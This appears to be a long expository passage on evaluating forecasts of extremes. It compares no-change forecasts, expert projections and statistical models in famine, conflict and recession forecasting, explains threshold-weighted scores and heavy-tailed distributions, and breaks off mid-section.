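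Mincer and Zarnowitz examined business economists' forecasts for 1953–1963. Of the 64 forecasts for years of rising national output, 43 underestimated the increase. Of the 14 forecasts for years of decline, three underestimated the fall, four overestimated it and seven got the direction wrong. They concluded that the underestimates mostly reflected cautious forecasts of growth in series that trended upwards. So some of the caution was a true bias, which the forecasters could have corrected by raising their forecasts.

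### Fairer tests

One remedy is to group cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. Mincer and Zarnowitz fitted a line that predicts outcomes from forecasts. For a good forecast, the line has a slope of one and passes through zero, so when the forecast is 20, the outcome averages 20. In the series with r = 0.9, the best forecast has a slope of one and no-change has a slope of 0.9. No-change fails this test because its high forecasts are too high on average, which is the opposite of the usual complaint. Fitting the line the wrong way round, to predict forecasts from outcomes, makes the better method look worse, with a slope of 0.81 for the best forecast and 0.9 for no-change.

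An analyst can also group cases by anything else that people knew beforehand. To study onsets, the analyst could take every month when the latest figure was below 30%, including months that no onset followed, and compare no-change forecasts with other forecasts across all of them.

Forecasters who know the grouping rule can manipulate a comparison that groups cases by forecast. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) describes a hypothetical weather agency that compares two rainfall systems only on heavy-rain cases. If a case counts when the observed rain reaches 20 mm, developers can improve a system's score by always forecasting the amount expected *given* at least 20 mm, however unlikely that much rain is. If a case counts only when the first system forecasts 20 mm, its developers can avoid the comparison by keeping every forecast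 at 19.9 mm. Competing systems can be adapted to the test in this way, unlike a no-change rule.

Threshold-weighted scores avoid the selection. They use every case but count only the part of the error that lies beyond the threshold. Taggart derived one for single-value forecasts by splitting the squared error into a part below the threshold and a part above it. With forecast x, outcome y and threshold a, the upper part is:

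| Case | Score |
|---|---|
| Forecast and outcome both below a | 0 |
| Miss: forecast below a, outcome above | (y − a)² |
| Both above a | (y − x)² |
| False alarm: forecast above a, outcome below | (x − a)² + 2(x − a)(a − y) |

The ordinary mean of what a forecaster expects still gets the best possible average score, so there is no reward for exaggerating.

Applied to the district with a threshold of 30, the score can compare no-change with two constant forecasts, 11% and 38%. In month 8, no-change scores (38 − 30)² = 64. Months 9 and 10 add 1 each and the quiet months add nothing, so the average over nine forecasts is 66/9, or 7.3. The constant 38% forecast is almost perfect in the crisis, but six false alarms raise its score. In month 2, when the outcome was 11%, its score is 8² + 2 × 8 × 19 = 368.

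| Forecast | Mean squared error, all months | Mean squared error, severe months only | Threshold-weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-change | 82.2 | 243.7 | 7.3 |
| Always 11 | 261.9 | 784.7 | 27.2 |
| Always 38 | 492.9 | 1.7 | 247.7 |

Permanent alarm scores very well if only the severe months are counted, but under the threshold-weighted score it is by far the worst of the three, and no-change is the best.

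No-change does not always score better. In the normal series with r = 0.9, it scores 0.0046 and the best mean forecast scores 0.0034 (lower is better). No-change's score is about a third higher, while its ordinary squared error is only 5% higher. The gap in the score is wider mainly because no-change forecasts are too high after peaks. No-change had seemed the better of the two when only the severe outcomes were counted.

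The score can also reveal a weakness that an overall average hides. In an example with artificial data, Taggart compared a system whose errors grew at high values with one whose errors had the same spread at all values. Their mean squared errors were 4.14 and 4.02, too close to tell apart with 10,000 cases. For the region above the threshold, the scores were 3.53 and 1.36. A method can therefore match others overall and be much worse on the cases that matter most, which is what critics suspect of no-change forecasts.

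For probabilistic forecasts, analysts use a threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score, which counts only the part of the score above a chosen threshold (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025, *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*). *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026), a paper on short-range rain forecasts, describes an easy way to calculate it, which is to raise every forecast value and outcome below the threshold to the threshold and then apply the ordinary score. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) points out that probability placed above the threshold still worsens the score when no extreme follows. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, this score restored the correct ranking of the forecasters, with 0.018 for the perfect one, 0.019 for the unconditional one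 and 0.575 for the extremist.

### How much the choice of score matters in practice

In a large test from weather forecasting, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a physics-based model from the European weather centre with three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. Earlier studies had disagreed about which kind of model forecast extremes better.

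The physics-based model was generally the best when scored only on the records that actually occurred. With the threshold-weighted squared error, an AI model called Aurora was generally the best, and the physics-based model was considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. The counts for heat records explain the reversal. The physics-based model forecast about one and a half times as many records as occurred. It missed 47% of the actual records, and 65% of its record forecasts were wrong. Aurora forecast only 0.38 times as many records as occurred. It missed 73% of the actual records, but only 29% of its record forecasts were wrong.

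AI weather models usually learn by minimising average error, so they shrink uncertain extremes towards the middle, as the best mean forecast does and no-change does not. Biegert and colleagues found that all four models contained similar amounts of information about the records, and that their rankings differed mainly because the models forecast extremes too often or too rarely.

They also warn that the threshold-weighted squared error does not treat misses and false alarms equally. A miss with the forecast 10 points below the threshold and the outcome 10 above scores 100, while a false alarm with the forecast 10 above and the outcome 10 below scores 300. This ratio comes from the mathematics of forecasting a mean and does not measure the harm done by either error. It also accounts for part of the heavy penalty on the permanent alarm in the district. An agency that fears a missed famine more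 than a wasted shipment would need a different score.

A short record without a crisis also cannot show that a forecaster was right to ignore disasters, whatever the scoring method. Up to month 7, the district had seen no crisis, and no-change had a perfect threshold-weighted score of zero. Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with samples of 100. When the threshold lay beyond every observation, the forecast that gave extremes the least probability scored best, even if the true distribution had a heavy tail.

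### The faults that remain

The most serious of the criticisms of no-change forecasts that survive a fair test is that they ignore information. Suppose there are 100 months in which the district's latest figure is 11%. In 10 of them the rains have failed, and 5 of those 10 are followed by a collapse that raises the figure to 38%. In all the other months the figure stays at 11%. After failed rains the outcome averages 24.5%, so the no-change forecast is 13.5 points too low on average. This bias is real because the agency knew about the rains before it made the forecast. Using that information would halve the mean squared error over the 100 months, from 36.5 to 18.2.

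Information of this kind is often available. Mincer and Zarnowitz compared nine sets of annual business forecasts with extrapolations from each series' own past. Six sets had smaller squared errors than the extrapolations, and for industrial production the errors were only 23% to 40% as large. The comparison covers all years, so it does not show that the forecasters' extra information would have helped in severe years.

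A point forecast can still leave out what the forecaster knows. After failed rains, the informed forecast of 24.5% is below the 30% threshold, so it also misses all five onsets and ties with no-change on the threshold-weighted squared error, at 3.2. Stating probabilities improves the score. A forecaster who gives collapse a 50% chance after failed rains and no chance otherwise has a threshold-weighted probability score of 0.20, compared with 0.40 for no-change. Even a forecaster who knows nothing about the rains and gives collapse a 5% chance every month scores 0.38. A no-change point forecast leaves out that 5% chance, which is a fault even when nobody can tell which months are dangerous.

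Missed onsets and false alarms also do unequal harm. If an unprepared collapse costs 20 times as much as preparing for one, preparation is worthwhile once the chance of collapse exceeds 5%. A no-change forecast used as a warning system produces about as many false alarms as missed onsets, regardless of how much harm each does.

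## The record in famine, war and recession forecasting

After a famine, a war or a recession, critics often accuse forecasters of having assumed that conditions would not change. All three fields have records long enough to check this. Researchers have compared expert and statistical forecasts of hunger and war directly with no-change forecasts. For recessions, the best evidence is how economists revised their forecasts as each one approached.

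### Food crises

Aid agencies grade hunger in five phases, which Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues (2026), in *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action*, describe roughly as follows:

| Phase | Name | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal | People can meet their essential needs for food and other goods |
| 2 | Stressed | People have just enough food but cannot afford some other needs |
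| 3 | Crisis | Gaps in food consumption, high acute malnutrition, or both |
| 4 | Emergency | Large gaps in food consumption, very high malnutrition, excess deaths |
| 5 | Famine | Extreme gaps in food consumption, starvation, very high mortality |

The scale comes from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, charities and other organisations whose working groups agree on a phase for each area. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government set up in 1985, uses the same scale but relies on its own analysts. According to *Predicting food crises using news streams*, experts weigh evidence that includes what people eat, their body mass, excess deaths and whether aid is present. An area reaches phase 3 when at least 20% of its people are in urgent need.

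Both organisations also project phases for the coming months, and aid can depend on these projections. In Zimbabwe, for example, a Red Cross drought plan starts some of its early aid only when FEWS NET projects phase 4.

*An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security projections* (Bertetti and colleagues, 2024) compared each of FEWS NET's short-term projections for 24 African countries and Yemen, from 2016 onwards, with the assessment in the next report, about four months later. It tested three simple rules in the same way.

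| Forecast | Areas in the correct phase |
|---|---|
| FEWS NET's projection | 78% |
| No-change | about 76% |
| The worse of the last two assessments | 74% |
| Same season last year | 67% |

FEWS NET's analysts, who studied rainfall, prices and harvests in detail, therefore beat no-change forecasts by only about two points. Their projections could still have been useful as warnings, because false alarms in stable areas offset correctly predicted changes in the average. A two-point lead could come from 12 correctly predicted changes and 10 false alarms per 100 areas, or from 3 correctly predicted changes and 1 false alarm.

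Accuracy also varied widely between countries. FEWS NET was right about 92% of the time in Uganda and Cameroon, where conditions were stable or changed for reasons analysts understood well, but only 60% of the time in South Sudan and 57% in Somalia. Bertetti and colleagues attribute most of the errors in South Sudan to conflict, which can break out quickly and unexpectedly. In Somalia, accuracy was especially low in late 2019, when far more rain fell than forecasters expected after a long drought, and flash floods displaced people. Experts, like no-change forecasts, do worst where conditions change abruptly. Only 1.3% of their errors were of two phases or more.

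#### Models against no-change

Statistical models have done better against no-change forecasts, at least for crises. Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, assembled monthly data for districts and provinces in 80 countries from 2007 to 2024. They forecast whether each area would be in crisis (phase 3 or worse) three, six and nine months ahead. Their no-change baseline repeated each area's latest known status.

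All of the study's models predicted crises better than no-change forecasts did. The gains were clearest in areas whose status changed during the period. In those areas, the best model had a Brier score of 0.16 on IPC data and 0.14 on FEWS NET data (lower is better). On FEWS NET data, a second model was significantly better than no-change only in those areas.

Two features of this comparison favour the models. First, the no-change baseline says either yes or no, so its Brier score is simply its error rate. If an area's status stays the same 80% of the time, a no-change forecast scores 0.20. A forecaster who always gives an 80% chance of no change scores 0.16 without knowing anything about which areas will change. Machefer and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. The models also led on F1, which combines missed crises and false alarms in yes-or-no forecasts, although the gain was smaller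 on FEWS NET data.

Second, selecting areas that changed is a mild form of conditioning on the outcome. A no-change forecast is always right in an area that never changes, so excluding those areas removes many of its successes. The best model still beat the no-change forecast significantly when Machefer and colleagues included every area, so the model's lead does not depend on the exclusion.

Machefer and colleagues also tried to forecast emergencies (phase 4 or worse) and escalations, in which an area enters a crisis or an existing crisis deepens. In a first test that left out past phases, only the crisis forecasts were satisfactory, and the researchers did not pursue the other two. Emergencies made up 1% to 4% of cases in a typical test period, and escalations 2% to 5%. In one version of the data, a typical four-month test period had 1,570 cases, of which about 16 were emergencies. With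 so few examples, it is hard to train a model or judge its accuracy.

The best evidence that models beat no-change forecasts concerns moderately severe conditions that are common in the data. The models distinguished crises from non-crises almost perfectly in Yemen and South Sudan, where crises were frequent. They did poorly in countries where crises were rare, and more data did not necessarily help. Results for Nigeria were weak despite over 11,000 test cases.

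In the models, the strongest predictor of a crisis was the local level of food prices, which had no detectable causal effect on the chance of a crisis three months later. High prices may just mark places that are usually at risk. Sharp rises in conflict were among the weakest predictors, yet Machefer and colleagues estimate that these rises increased the chance of a crisis by about 2 to 5 percentage points, depending on the conflict data. These estimates are only moderately robust to unmeasured causes. The findings are consistent with a model that ranks places well by lasting risk but is much weaker at predicting sudden shocks.

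#### Experts who warn too much

Backer and Billing (2021), in *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa*, examined official projections for 25 countries from 2009 to 2020. Overall accuracy was 84%, but it fell sharply as food insecurity rose, and the errors leaned towards projecting too much hunger. *Five levels of famine prevention* cites their finding that forecasts of famine itself were accurate only 29% of the time. If forecasters had generally assumed that conditions would stay the same, their projections would instead have usually been too mild before a food crisis and about right on average.

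Seyffer and colleagues found the same tendency in Somalia from 2017 to 2025, in projections by both organisations:

| Projection compared with later assessment | FEWS NET | IPC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct phase | 61.8% | 64.5% |
| Too severe | 26.6% | 22.0% |
| Too mild | 11.6% | 13.6% |

FEWS NET's projections were too pessimistic more than twice as often as they were too optimistic. The two columns are not directly comparable, because FEWS NET's projections were made about four to eight months ahead and most of the IPC's only two to five. For both organisations, fewer than half of the projections of phases 3 and 4 were correct, and a projection of phase 4 was more often followed by a milder phase than by phase 4.

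Seyffer and colleagues grouped the errors by the phase that analysts had projected, so the pattern does not come from picking out disasters afterwards. The ends of the scale explain part of the pattern, because a phase 1 projection can never be too severe and a phase 5 projection can never be too mild. But they cannot explain why too-severe projections far outnumbered too-mild ones across all phases.

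Some of these errors look like persistence. The largest came near the end of the droughts of 2017 and 2021–2023 or soon after them, and most overestimated hunger. Analysts seem to have expected the effects of drought to last longer than they did, and a no-change forecast also predicts too much hunger after a peak. Other errors came from expecting a change that did not happen. In mid-2020, FEWS NET overestimated how much hunger COVID-19 would soon cause, and it projected emergencies in parts of Yemen and Sudan that did not occur. Bertetti and colleagues found that the network's accuracy dropped most during this period.

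Over-warning may be a reasonable policy when a missed famine does far more harm than unnecessary preparation. But the agency cannot tell from a single projected phase how likely the famine is, because analysts may project phase 4 either as the most likely outcome or as a precaution.

A projection of famine can also count as an error because it brought in enough food aid to prevent the famine. *Five levels of famine prevention* suggests this as one explanation for the 29% figure. The explanation is plausible, but the accuracy figures alone cannot show how many of the false alarms were famines that aid prevented. Researchers would need to estimate what would have happened without the aid.

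#### Doubts about the outcomes themselves

These studies all treat the later official assessment as the truth, but a team led by Erin Lentz of the University of Texas at Austin has found that IPC assessments tend to undercount hunger. *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* (Tasoff 2025), a summary of the research, reports that the team examined nearly 10,000 assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. Using the same underlying data as the IPC's analysts, the team estimated that 293.1 million people were in phase 3 or worse. The official figure was 226.9 million, so the assessments may have missed more than one in five people in urgent need.

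Unusually many assessments fell just below the 20% threshold for phase 3. The researchers think working groups choose the lower figure when the evidence conflicts because they fear being accused of exaggerating.

If an area moves from phase 2 to phase 3 but officials record it as phase 2, an analyst's correct projection of phase 3 counts as a false alarm, and a no-change forecast counts as correct. Such errors would make no-change forecasts look more accurate than they were, and analysts more alarmist. This could account for some of the apparent over-warning about phase 3. It explains less about phase 4, because the evidence of undercounting concerns the boundary between phases 2 and 3.

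### War

Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run a conflict forecasting project called VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System. In its first competition, teams used data up to August 2020 to forecast how the number of deaths from armed conflict involving a state would change in Africa between October 2020 and March 2021. A no-change baseline predicted zero change everywhere.

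Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that no-change forecasts beat most of the models on common scores. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful. For example, most of the country-level models did not predict the spread of fighting from Mozambique into Tanzania in October 2020.

Peace is so common that predicting it everywhere is hard to beat. Hegre and colleagues counted each country in each month as one observation and found no deaths in 87% of them. When they divided the map into squares about 55 kilometres wide at the equator, the share was 99%. A model's small errors in these quiet places can outweigh the accuracy it gains where violence changes.

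Suppose, for example, that violence stays the same in 90 of 100 country-months and rises or falls by one unit on the competition's logarithmic scale in the other 10. A model gets the direction of all ten changes right and predicts half the size of each, but it also predicts a change of 0.06 in each of the 90 country-months with no change.

| | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
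| No-change | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Model | 0.104 | 0.028 |

The model's absolute error is slightly higher than the no-change forecast's, even though the model predicted every change and the no-change forecast predicted none. The model's squared error, which gives small mistakes very little weight, is much lower.

The real competition had a similar problem. One of its scores was the absolute error plus a penalty for predicting the wrong direction, and no country-level model beat no-change on it. The independent judges didn't use this score to choose the winners, because it rewarded models for staying close to no change. They used squared error instead and concluded that some approaches beat no-change. No-change therefore beat most models partly because of how the forecasts were scored, and the missed outbreaks are a more serious weakness.

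#### A second challenge, with probabilities

The organisers of the next VIEWS challenge asked for a probability distribution instead of a single number, partly because the best single forecast for a tense but peaceful country is usually close to zero deaths. Thirteen teams made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using data up to the previous October, and for July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024.

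Hegre and colleagues also scored simple benchmarks. One predicted zero deaths everywhere. The no-change benchmark repeated the last known month's figure for the whole forecast period, with a narrow spread around it. A third used the country's last 12 monthly figures as the possible outcomes, and a fourth drew them from 20 years of records for all countries. The table shows their country-level continuous ranked probability scores, where lower is better.

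| Year | Zero deaths | No-change | Country's last 12 months | Worldwide record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 | 23.6 |
| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 22.5 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 | 31.4 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 | 86.6 |
| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 | 120.3 |
| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 | 52.7 |
| Average | 56.8 | 158.2 | 49.4 | 56.2 |

The no-change forecast beat the forecast of zero deaths in each of the first four years. All four benchmarks did badly in 2022, when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The benchmark based on the worldwide record scored best that year because it assigned every country some chance of a large war, but it only barely beat the forecast of zero deaths.

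In 2023, the no-change forecast scored 679, more than twelve times the zero forecast's 53.5. The zero forecast's score equals the average number of deaths per country-month. A forecast cannot be too low by more than the number of people who died, so underestimates, including missed outbreaks, can account for at most 53.5 points of the no-change score. At least 625 points must come from predicting deaths that did not occur.

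The largest error of the no-change forecast in this record probably came from Ethiopia. The war in the Tigray region was extremely deadly in 2022, and a peace agreement in November ended most of the fighting just after the October cut-off. A no-change forecast from October would have projected the war's deaths through all of 2023. This false alarm was a much larger error than the failure to foresee the invasion of Ukraine.

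A single extreme case can dominate an average, so it helps to look also at the ignorance score, which depends only on the probability that a forecast gave to the range of deaths that occurred. On this measure no-change beat the zero forecast in every year, including 2023, and averaged 1.14 against 1.59 (lower is better). In most country-months the latest figure was a useful guide. A benchmark based on the country's last 12 months did better still, at 0.65. It also assumes that the recent past will continue, but it allows for variation in deaths from month to month instead of relying only on the last month.

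For the small map squares, no-change did worse than the zero forecast on the main score in all six years. Fighting often moves from one square to the next, so the square with the most deaths this month may be quiet in three months even if the war goes on. Hegre and colleagues got better results with a benchmark that also used neighbouring squares. How well no-change works depends on the size of the area as well as the length of the forecast.

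#### What the models add

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes models entered in the challenge for map squares in Africa and the Middle East. The models first estimate the chance that anyone will die in a square, then the number of deaths if someone does. Across the yearly tests, they did better on three scores than benchmarks built from past conflict, with few exceptions.

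The overall scores differed very little, because almost every square was peaceful and was forecast to be. Mittermaier and colleagues therefore simulated forecasts of varying quality and found that, with so many peaceful squares, even small differences in score can reflect sizeable improvements. When they ranked the models country by country, the benchmarks did better in countries without violence, but the new models clearly led in country-years in which violence occurred. Selecting country-years by outcome favours any model that predicts more violence than its rivals, so the scores across all squares are better evidence that the new models had skill.

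This skill depends heavily on past conflict. Mittermaier and colleagues explain that conflict history is often the only detailed information that changes from month to month, and that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will break out. Food crisis models have a similar weakness. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes HydraNet, a neural network that uses only past patterns of violence in space and time, with no political or economic data. On the paper's main measure, HydraNet outperformed an earlier VIEWS model that used a much wider range of information. A model of this kind can learn how wars spread and fade, but it has almost no information for forecasting a new war in a country with no recent violence nearby.

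The organisers planned to publish their evaluation of the forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 separately, after the period ended. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which presents another conflict forecasting model, reports conflict deaths in 77 countries for almost the same months, August 2024 to July 2025. Ukraine had 57,166 deaths, Israel and the Palestinian territories 17,427, the Democratic Republic of the Congo 14,537 and Sudan 10,506. Fighting was already under way in all of these places in April 2024, so a forecast that existing wars would continue was right about where most of the deaths would occur.

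Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and opened a new front, so a forecast based on deaths inside Russia in April would probably have been far below the actual 10,243. The same kind of forecast for Russia and Ukraine combined would have missed by a much smaller proportion. Whether an event counts as an outbreak can therefore depend on the area the forecast covers.

### Recessions

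Economists have a poor record of forecasting recessions. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, studied forecasts of economic growth for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, and found 153.

The average private-sector forecast had predicted only 5 of these 153 recessions by April of the year before. By October of the recession year, it had predicted 118, but forecasters still expected growth in the other 35. The average error shrank over those 18 months from 5.85 percentage points of growth to 0.41.

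Forecasts from official organisations were almost identical to private ones, so both groups missed the same recessions. Professional forecasts for the following year usually start near the country's average growth, whatever happened last year, so neither group was making a no-change forecast. The forecasts then move towards the outcome, but often too slowly.

For example, suppose forecasters expect growth of 3% when news arrives that makes a 2% fall the best estimate. If they close a quarter of the remaining gap each month, their monthly forecasts are 1.75%, 0.81%, 0.11% and −0.42%. They do not predict a recession until the fourth month, although they had the information they needed in the first. A no-change forecast of growth would not move until new growth figures came out. It would then change to the latest figure, whether or not the fall was likely to last.

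The count of 5 out of 153 does not prove that forecasters were slow, because An, Jalles and Loungani picked these years by their outcome. News of a recession may also arrive gradually, and good forecasts would then fall gradually too. A better test would use revisions from all years. If forecasters used news fully, a downward revision this month would not help to predict another next month. In the example, each cut is followed by a smaller one, so anyone who noticed the pattern could improve the forecasts.

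Other results in the study support the idea that forecasters revise slowly. They also made slow revisions in years without a recession. In recession years they revised faster, but not fast enough to avoid large errors. They missed strong booms as well, which suggests a general reluctance to predict growth far from normal rather than a specific failure to recognize bad news. They generally expected recession years to be different, but greatly underestimated the difference.

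#### Since 2018

The pandemic showed that economists can revise quickly when the cause of a recession is obvious. In January 2020 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.3% that year. That forecast missed the onset of the recession, but no analysis of ordinary economic data from 2019 could have revealed the pandemic. By April, after governments had closed much of the economy, the IMF had cut its forecast by more than six points, to a fall of 3%, which was close to the outcome. A no-change forecast based on growth in 2019 would still have predicted expansion.

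Two years later, forecasters made the opposite mistake. As US inflation rose and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply, many economists predicted a recession for 2023. In the *Wall Street Journal*'s October 2022 survey, economists on average gave a 63% chance of a recession within 12 months. In December, Federal Reserve policymakers' median forecast was that output would grow by only 0.5% over 2023 and unemployment would reach 4.6% by the end of the year.

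No recession came. Output grew by about 3% over the year, and unemployment was still below 4% in December. A no-change forecast of the unemployment rate would have been almost exactly right. The economists had good reason to expect a recession, because earlier steep rises in interest rates had often ended in one.

A single year without a recession doesn't show that 63% was the wrong probability. If it was right, we would expect no recession after about 37 of 100 such forecasts. But a study that looks only at recessions leaves out false alarms like this one.

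### The three fields side by side

The recession column in this table has no score for the no-change rule because An, Jalles and Loungani compared private forecasts with official ones, not with that rule.

| | Food crises | War | Recessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Bertetti and colleagues; Machefer and colleagues; Seyffer and colleagues | Hegre and colleagues; Mittermaier and colleagues | An, Jalles and Loungani |
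| Design | Projected phases or crisis forecasts against later official assessments | Forecast deaths, or changes in deaths, against recorded deaths | Growth forecasts before and during 153 recessions in 63 countries |
| Baseline | Latest phase or crisis status | Latest monthly deaths, or zero change | Official forecasts |
| Average result | Experts 78%, no-change about 76%; models beat no-change on crises | No-change beat most models in the first competition; in the second, tree-based models beat simple benchmarks | Private and official forecasts almost identical |
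| Severe or new cases | Models could not forecast emergencies or escalations satisfactorily | Most models missed outbreaks in peaceful places | 5 of 153 predicted by the previous April, 118 by October of the year itself |
| Errors in the other direction | Experts projected severe phases too often | No-change hugely overestimated deaths in 2023 | Many economists predicted a US recession for 2023 that did not come |

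## How extrapolation behaves in the tail of a distribution

Forecasts of hunger, war and economic growth have been far more accurate for ordinary conditions than for extreme ones. Part of the reason is mathematical and has little to do with what is being forecast. No-change forecasts and trend lines track the middle of a distribution, and the tail can change a lot while the middle hardly moves.

The table gives the chance that a normally distributed quantity with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one exceeds various thresholds, first as it stands and then after three different changes. The last column uses a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed curve, rescaled to the same average and standard deviation as the original.

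| Threshold | Original normal | Average up by 0.5 | Standard deviation up by a fifth | Heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 20.2% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 0.62% | 0.69% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.31% |

### A small shift in the average

When the average of a normal distribution rises by half a standard deviation, the chance of a value more than 1 standard deviation above the old average roughly doubles, while the chance of a value more than 3 standard deviations above it rises nearly fivefold. In percentage points, the increase is larger at the lower threshold, at 15 points compared with half a point. Most of the additional high values are therefore moderate, but an agency that prepares only for values above the higher threshold will face almost five times as many emergencies.

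The multiplier grows with the threshold because a normal curve falls ever more steeply away from its centre. Moving the average up by d multiplies the height of the curve at a point c by

e^(cd − d²/2).

With d = 0.5, that is about 1.5 at c = 1, 4.0 at c = 3 and 6.5 at c = 4.

Ordinary accuracy scores change little after such a shift. A forecaster who keeps predicting the old average of zero has a mean squared error of 1.25 instead of 1, so the typical error is 12% larger. A no-change forecast adapts to the new level, so its errors soon return to their previous size. The shift is also hard to detect in the data. With 16 independent observations, the standard error of the average is 0.25, so a rise of 0.5 is only just distinguishable from chance.

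### Changes in spread, and growth-at-risk

A forecast can get the average exactly right and still miss a growing risk of extreme values. In the table, raising the standard deviation by a fifth increases the chance of exceeding 3 as much as raising the average by half a standard deviation, but leaves the average at zero. In the heavy-tailed column, the average and standard deviation are both unchanged, and only the shape of the distribution differs.

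Economists have studied such changes most closely in the growth of national output. In *Vulnerable Growth*, Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2016) estimated how the whole distribution of future US growth depends on current conditions, an approach now known as growth-at-risk. They used quantile regression, which fits a line to a chosen percentile of the outcomes instead of their average. For the 5th percentile, the method multiplies each outcome's distance from the line by 0.95 if the outcome is below the line and by 0.05 if it is above, then picks the line with the smallest total. About 5% of outcomes fall below that line.

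Their predictors were current growth and a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago index of financial conditions that combines 105 measures of financial activity. When financial conditions tightened, the lower percentiles of growth over the next quarter and the next year fell sharply, while the upper ones hardly moved. Current growth helped forecast the median but not the tails, so anyone extrapolating recent growth would have missed most of the change in risk.

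In this case, the median falls as the spread widens. Both changes lower the bottom percentiles, but they offset each other at the top. Suppose growth is normally distributed with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Its 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.5% and 5.5%. If the mean drops to 1% and the standard deviation rises to 2.7 points, they become −3.4% and 5.4%. The 5th percentile falls by about four points and the 95th barely changes, even though both distributions are symmetric. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone found that a simple model of this kind reproduced their main result.

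They also tested the method on quarters it had not been fitted to, starting with data up to 1992 and adding one quarter at a time until 2015. The estimated percentiles were almost identical to those from the full record, even though the early estimates used data with no crisis like that of 2008. However, the test used revised data, which forecasters could not have had at the time. Amburgey and McCracken (2023), in *On the real‐time predictive content of financial condition indices for growth*, reconstructed earlier versions of the financial index to remove that advantage from such tests.

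Policy institutions adopted the idea quickly. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) describes a successor that builds risk distributions around consensus forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation. Academic economists have been more skeptical. In *When Is Growth at Risk?*, Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) examined 13 advanced economies and separated the information that financial data share with other economic data from the information found only in financial data. The purely financial information added very little, and they could estimate only the mean of the growth distribution well. None of their models predicted the 2008 crisis, and the forecast spread widened only after credit markets had seized up late that year. In early 2020 financial data indicated sooner that growth was falling, but no model came close to predicting the size of the slump.

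Brownlees and Souza (2021) found in *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk* that GARCH, a standard volatility model, forecast the risk of a slump in growth as well as quantile regression did across 24 countries, or slightly better. A GARCH model widens its forecast distribution after large surprises and narrows it again as they recede, which is in effect a damped no-change forecast of the spread. Much of the predictability of slump risk may therefore come from persistence in volatility rather than in growth.

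The most recent tests give mixed results. Du, Escanciano and Pei (2026), in *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall*, examined which of 64 possible predictors help to forecast average growth in the worst outcomes for the G7 economies. For the United States, an automatic selection procedure kept no financial predictors, but a purpose-built statistical test rejected the model that used past growth alone. The data can evidently contain information that is too weak for a forecasting procedure to pick up.

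Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, added a measure of disagreement in the minutes of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee to forecasts for 2008–2026. The measure improved accuracy mainly in the centre of the distribution. In the lower part, it helped only in models that already included financial conditions and a large set of other public data, and then at the 20th and 25th percentiles but not the 5th. They conclude that downside risk still depends primarily on financial conditions. Together, these studies support the claim that the lower tail of growth moves more than the upper one, but they offer much less support for the claim that forecasters can detect that movement in time.

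### Why past variation misleads when tails are heavy

Under a normal distribution, a rise of more than four standard deviations has a chance of about 0.003%, or once in 2,600 years with monthly data. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, the chance is about 0.3%, or once in 27 years. Raising the threshold from four standard deviations to eight widens the gap, dividing the heavy-tailed chance by about eight and the normal chance by about 50 billion.

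A forecaster usually cannot tell from 100 months of data which of the two distributions applies. Heavy tails make moderate moves less common, so most months look calmer than under a normal distribution. The expected number of rises above two standard deviations is 2.3 if the distribution is normal and 2.0 if it is heavy-tailed, a difference too small to detect. A rise above four standard deviations would settle the question, but 73% of heavy-tailed records of this length do not contain one.

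The estimated standard deviation is unreliable too. In this heavy-tailed distribution, moves of more than four standard deviations in either direction occur in only 0.6% of months but account for 31% of the variance. A standard deviation estimated from a record without such moves will typically be about a sixth too small. A forecaster who then assumes normality will underestimate the chance of extreme moves, because the estimated spread is too narrow and a normal distribution's tails are too thin.

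### One big jump or many smaller steps

Heavy tails also affect how a series reaches an extreme level, and so whether there is a trend to extrapolate beforehand. Suppose a series rises by 8 over two months, and the monthly changes are independent, each with a standard deviation of one. The rise could be two steps of 4, or one step of 8 and one of zero.

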